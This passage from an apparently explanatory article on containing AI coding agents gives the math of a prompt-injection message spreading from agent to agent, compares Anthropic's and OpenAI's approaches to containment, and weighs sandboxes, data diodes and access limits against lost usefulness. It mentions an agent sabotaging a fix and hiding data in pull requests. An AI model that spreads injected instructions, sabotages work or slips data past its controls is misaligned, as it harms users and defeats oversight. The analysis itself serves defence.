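m × p > 1.

If a message compromises 0.1% of the agents that receive it, each compromised agent would have to reach more than 1,000 others for the attack to keep spreading. If an attacker refined the message until it worked on 5% of agents, just over 20 would be enough. Against this kind of spread, the model's resistance and a limit on how many messages an assistant may send without approval both matter a great deal.

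Anthropic says developers should first contain the agent through its environment and then steer the model's behaviour. OpenAI wants to ensure that no single break-in opens a route to the internet. Both positions are compatible with most of the criticism. Saxe and Keirstead want controls that the companies have since partly adopted, and the Trail of Bits result is an argument against relying on one virtual machine, not against isolation in general.

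Even an inescapable sandbox would not prevent the three harms in the table that happen through permitted work. For example, better virtual machines don't make a sabotaged fix easier to spot.

### What it costs to cut access

Keirstead also mentions the hardware data diode, a device that lets data travel in only one direction and is standard in high-security tests. The coding agent could receive the issue and the libraries through a diode, but it would need a second channel to return the fix. The earlier points about hidden data in pull requests would apply to that channel.

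Less drastic limits also reduce what an agent can do. In claude.ai, code runs in a temporary container with no access to the user's files. Anthropic notes that this keeps the possible damage very small but restricts what Claude can do just as much. Limiting the bug-fixing agent to restricted types of data reduced the number of bugs it fixed by about a third.

Anthropic argues that refusing access also has a growing downside. A year before its May 2026 article, it would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic says its developers get more done because of it. In April 2026, however, the company held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the damage the model could do.

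The separation interferes with some tasks much more than others. An agent that answers questions about a database only needs to read it, and Anthropic considers such an agent suitable for far wider use than one that can change live data. The company in the running example could sort its bugs similarly. Most fixes probably don't touch cloud storage, so the agent could make them in a sandbox with no connection to the storage tests. The company could start a separate session for the few that do.
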